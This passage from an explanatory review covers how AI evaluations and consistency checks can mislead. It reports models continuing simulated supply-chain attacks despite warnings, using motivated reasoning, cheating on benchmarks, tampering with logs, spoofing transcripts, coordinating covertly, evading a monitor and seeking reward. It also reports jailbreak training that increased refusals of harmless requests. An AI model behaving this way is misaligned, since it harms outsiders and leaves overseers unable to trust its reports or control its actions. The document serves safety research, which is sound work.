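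With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. By the rule of three, the true rate of stopping could be as high as about 12%, but clarifications this strong should have stopped nearly every attack. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25.

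These results look worse than those from Anthropic's replays, in which a single plain statement stopped the original plan, but the two tests differ in several ways. AISI also counted preparations for an attack, and it put the clarifications in a summary of earlier work, while Anthropic put its statement in a result the model had just received. Anthropic's reminders worked much less well after only one turn, so the position of a warning may matter as much as its content.

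Comparing a model's answers with its conduct is one way to check consistency. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in only three models, all from Anthropic.

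The researchers also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. For instance, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 kinds favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion, so this supports the researchers' view that the model engaged in motivated reasoning. But the researchers already knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have overlooked invalid arguments for that conclusion.

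### Better conduct or better recognition of tests?

To see how common such attacks were, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
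| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that don't look like a test.

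OpenAI's models got worse, as AISI had already reported in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In 89% of runs, Astra's reasoning correctly identified the results it received as fabricated. Recognising a simulation can make a model look more dangerous than it is, so Astra's 32% result may overstate what it would do on a real network. A model can also look safer than it is if it suspects that its alignment is being tested.

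Some of the low rates are also weak evidence of restraint. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its transcript in 153 of 200 runs, and might have attacked more often with more time.

Anthropic built its own simulation of the incidents and found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs with Mythos 5, 31% with Opus 5 and 33% with Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 again had the highest rate, but the rate for Mythos 5.1 was about a hundred times AISI's figure. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke misconduct. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

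In October, Anthropic and AISI published their assessments of the AISI incident on the same day. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or awareness of being tested. Their agreement about Mythos 5 is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because they had studied the same incident and shared their results. AISI also used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to run its scenarios and classify the models' responses.

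### Successful runs that turned out to be cheating

Reading transcripts can also change benchmark results. Rechecking apparent failures can show that a model was not at fault, as in the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, but rereading successful runs can lower its score. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. If an agent appears to succeed on 50 of 100 such tasks and 16% of those successes are cheating, its score without the cheating is 42. The true score could be lower, because reviewers may have missed some cheating.

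Agents may also try to make cheating harder to find. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the company's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents had been working on a benchmark called ExploitGym and within four hours had developed a way to cheat on all of it. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

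According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A reviewer who relies on transcripts alone could therefore be wrong about what an agent did. Logs that the agent can't alter, such as network traffic records kept on another machine, would provide a separate check.

### When a model reads the transcript

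People can't read 481 million transcripts, so models do most of the reading. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, built on Opus 4.8, would have caught the earlier incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

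Removing the reasoning can also make detection worse. The same monitor caught the unreleased research model's break-in mainly because that model's reasoning mentioned the harm it had caused. Otherwise, the monitor would probably have missed the break-in. An auditor could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and review anything either version flags, though this would also produce more false alarms.

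A monitor may also miss the same errors as the model it checks, especially if both come from the same developer. Anthropic's researchers designed the automated graders for their review and read some of the flagged cases, but they couldn't check every verdict. They trust comparisons between replays more than any single rate, because a grader that is equally strict in both conditions distorts the difference between the rates less than the rates themselves.

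The replays also differed from the original event. Mythos 5's summary of its work had called the maintainer a "persona", which suggested an invented character. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones in every replay, even those without clarifications. The neutral words represented the maintainer's real status more fairly, but because of the change, the replays don't show exactly how often the original summary would have led to an attack.

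The developer often controls the evidence too. OpenAI decided what to redact, although the investigators said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise. Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the misconduct and whether the planned fixes would work. Anthropic searched its own training records for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no definite answer.

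## What happens when a model is trained to pass these checks?

A developer who finds that a model fails a check may train the model until it passes. A contradiction after training still proves an error, but a pass can become much weaker evidence.

Suppose half of all models are reliable, and that 90% of reliable models and 30% of unreliable ones pass a check. A model that passes has a 75% chance of being reliable. If developers train all their models on the check, perhaps 99% of the reliable ones and 95% of the unreliable ones will pass. The chance that a passing model is reliable falls to 51%, unless the training also made some of the unreliable models reliable.

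The effect of training a model to pass these checks depends on how it learns to pass them. A chess program can pass all the consistency checks described earlier either by playing well or by scoring every position as a draw. Training on those checks alone would reward both equally.

### Truth and other consistent patterns

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to train on consistency in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a language model had learned about the truth. This can differ from what the model writes, because a model trained on human text may repeat popular misconceptions. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity and left the model itself unchanged.

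The researchers showed the model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The probe gave a probability a that "yes" was the true answer and a probability b that "no" was. Training adjusted the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

(a − (1 − b))² + min(a, b)²

The squared difference on the left is the consistency term, which is zero when a and b add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 50% to everything, so the confidence term on the right penalises it unless a or b is close to 0. The confidence term alone would not be enough, because a probe could satisfy it by giving both answers a probability of 0. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the loss is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

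The loss doesn't use correct answers, yet the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. The loss also doesn't determine which of a probe's two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide this when they measured accuracy.

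Truth is not the only pattern that makes the loss zero. Here is a probe that has learned only whether a question mentions an animal:

| Question | Right answer | a | b | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

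The probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but it is right only half the time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can be this consistent and confident while tracking any feature that divides questions into two groups.

The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many runs they sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts instead included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion.

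Farquhar and colleagues expect that using more rules of logic could improve the method by removing crude distractions such as "Banana", but wouldn't solve the problem. A language model can better predict text by many different people if it represents what each of them believes, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. However, the experiments don't prove that the probes had found Alice's beliefs. The probes might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

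### Labels that predict each other

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses consistency to train the language model itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a set of claims as true or false without any answer key, then train it on those labels. ICM searches for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − number of contradictions

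The model estimates the probability of each label given all the other claims and their labels, so the sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model recognises. α sets how much this sum counts relative to contradictions.

One of the researchers' examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. With invented probabilities and α = 1, the scores might be:

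| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

Calling everything true makes the labels very easy to predict, so it would score highest without the penalty for contradictions. Logic doesn't determine which of the other three rows the model ends up with, so the result depends on what the model already associates with harmlessness.

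With thousands of claims, there are too many combinations of labels to try them all. ICM starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, fixing any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and some that lower it, especially early on, which helps it escape a bad start.

Wen and colleagues compared models trained on these labels with models trained on existing ones:

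| Task | Existing labels | ICM labels | Probe of the kind Burns and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The existing labels were correct answers, except in the third task, where each came from one person. That task also had no independent ground truth, since the test counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of four people. In the blog task, ICM did far better than human annotators, who were right 60% of the time.

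The researchers also used ICM in training a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic model did the scoring.

ICM's labels were no better than random guesses when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. This happened because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with mentioning the sun.

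*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why training on coherence can work. A few labelled examples fit many different rules, and a language model is flexible enough to learn any of them. Training that favours behaviour that is likely as a whole under the original model also favours rules that fit the enormous amount of text that model was trained on. In this account, the useful information comes from that text, and training on coherence is a way to extract it.

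The same reasoning suggests that ICM will extract whatever idea is most prominent, true or not. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods, including a substitute for ICM that needs less computation and had produced similarly accurate labels. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

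Canavan and colleagues also looked for malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as might be the case in practice. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the larger of two models but only 0.67 with the smaller. None of the other methods exceeded 0.75. They warn that failures like these can go unnoticed, because people would use such methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check the results against.

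### Copying the better answer

Training on consistency is safer when the developer knows which of two conflicting answers is better. Language models sometimes agree with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy). They may also answer a harmful request when the user hides it in a role-play or a long list of harmless questions (a jailbreak). In both cases, the model often responds well to the same prompt without the opinion or disguise.

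Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used the model's response to the plain prompt as the target for the altered one. One version of their method trained the model to write the same response to both prompts, and another trained its internal activity to be similar. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | Before training | Same response | Similar internal activity |
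|---|---|---|---|
| Did not choose the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Right answers to plain exam questions | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Complied with jailbreaks (ClearHarm test) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answered harmless questions that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answered harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training on responses nearly eliminated compliance with these jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. A jailbreak test alone would not have shown this, and a model that refused everything would have scored best on it. The two tests of harmless requests had only 86 and 105 prompts, so the size of the increase in refusals is uncertain. Sycophancy fell slightly in Gemini and more in some weaker models, such as Gemma 2 27B, which improved from 70.4% to 80.0%.

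The tests used different questions from the training, and some used new kinds of jailbreak, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. The method didn't have to find a compromise between a good answer and a bad one, so it worked better than ArbitrageForecaster, which made forecasts consistent without reliably improving them. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when they were asked plainly but answered when they were disguised. They note that without such a filter, the method could make a model consistently unsafe.

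### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest answers from people, rewards an answer for helping to predict somebody else's. A separate predictor estimates how likely another participant is to give the answer they gave, before and after seeing yours. Your payoff is

log(probability after seeing your answer) − log(probability before)

Suppose you and another reviewer each inspect a product and say whether it is faulty. Each of you honestly says yes half the time, and your honest answers agree in 80% of cases. The predictor knows this, so your answer moves its estimate that the other reviewer will agree with you from 50% to 80%. You earn log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the other reviewer does agree and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if not. If the other reviewer is honest, your average payoff is:

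| Your strategy | How often the other reviewer agrees | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 80% | 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 0.19 |
| Always say yes | 50% | −0.22 |
| Say the opposite of what you think | 20% | −0.64 |

Honesty pays best, although nobody ever finds out whether the product was faulty.

The table assumes that the other reviewer is honest. If you both say the opposite of what you think, you still agree in 80% of cases and each get 0.19. If you both always say yes, you each get 0.47, which is more than you would get if you were both honest. This lasts only until the predictor learns to predict yes every time. Your answer then no longer improves its predictions, so the payoff falls to zero.

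*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the method to language models. A known theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium when all participants and predictors share the same beliefs about how answers are related, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. It also shows that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The paper proves an approximate version for participants with different beliefs, as long as there are many participants and predictors drawn from the same population. Neither theorem rules out collusion, since both cover only one participant changing strategy at a time.

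In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was deliberately made deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones then recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters.

The predictor's small size may even have helped. A weak predictor relies more on the answer it sees because it can't work out the other answer alone as often as a strong one can, so an honest answer helps it more and a false one misleads it more. In tests, peer prediction could distinguish honest from deceptive answers by models over 100 times the predictor's size. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

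Collusion was a problem in some tests. With four participants and a seven-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. A smaller predictor was less vulnerable to collusion, but its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

Even without colluding, participants can agree because they share a mistake. An answer that repeats a common misconception may predict other models' answers very well. This may be one reason the method worked much better in some subjects than others. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so training on the scores there could make a model less accurate. Qiu and colleagues instead suggest that the method worked better in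 science and mathematics because models' beliefs differ less there.

### Honest when the grader rewards honesty

A model can also learn to pass checks in general by working out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as a model that does what its developers intend.

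To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents rather than simply stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might have recognised the test.

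Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The left-hand column shows that the late version's honesty depended much more on its estimate of what the grader wanted. An evaluator who saw only the right-hand column would instead conclude that further training had made the model more honest.

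The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports. It also appeared in harmless choices of programming style, where the late version was more likely to choose the style it believed the grader preferred. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the late version was not much more sensitive than the early one. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. But all these versions came from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues can't be sure that the documents changed only the intended beliefs.

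If a reward-seeking model fails a check, training on that check may teach it only that graders reward a different answer in that situation. Its behaviour might then improve on similar tests but stay the same where it expects no grader.

### Keeping some checks out of training

A developer can keep some checks out of training and use them only for testing. One objection is that this leaves known faults in place. If a model changes its medical advice when a user states a wrong opinion, it would be irresponsible to leave that fault unfixed just to measure it. Consistency training also shows that training on a check can bring real improvements when the developer knows which answer to copy.

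The developer can train on some checks and test with others. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations, which is enough to split between training and testing. Using the same check on new questions is not enough, because a model that has learned to make its forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 100% will do so for new events too. A conditional probability check would be a better test of that model, since ArbitrageForecaster did worse on that check after repairing its forecasts for negation consistency.

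A check can also become a target without any training on it. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, none of them reliable, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing a held-out check by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the developer releases the version that passes, its result is almost no evidence that it is reliable. The developer should use a held-out check sparingly and record every attempt, including the failures. After using a check to choose a version, the developer needs a new check to test that version.

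The case for keeping a check out of training is strongest when a model can pass it by being consistently wrong, as with the probes and peer prediction. It is weaker for jailbreaks, where the right response is usually clear and leaving the fault in place could cause serious harm. A developer who trains on jailbreaks still needs a separate test of harmless requests.

Holding checks back gives less protection against reward-seeking, because a model may recognise a new test and guess what its grader rewards. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help here. It uses documents and training to give a model opposite beliefs about the grader, then compares how the model behaves under each. But they had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If it finds no reward-seeking in a new model, that could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that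 the documents failed to change its beliefs.
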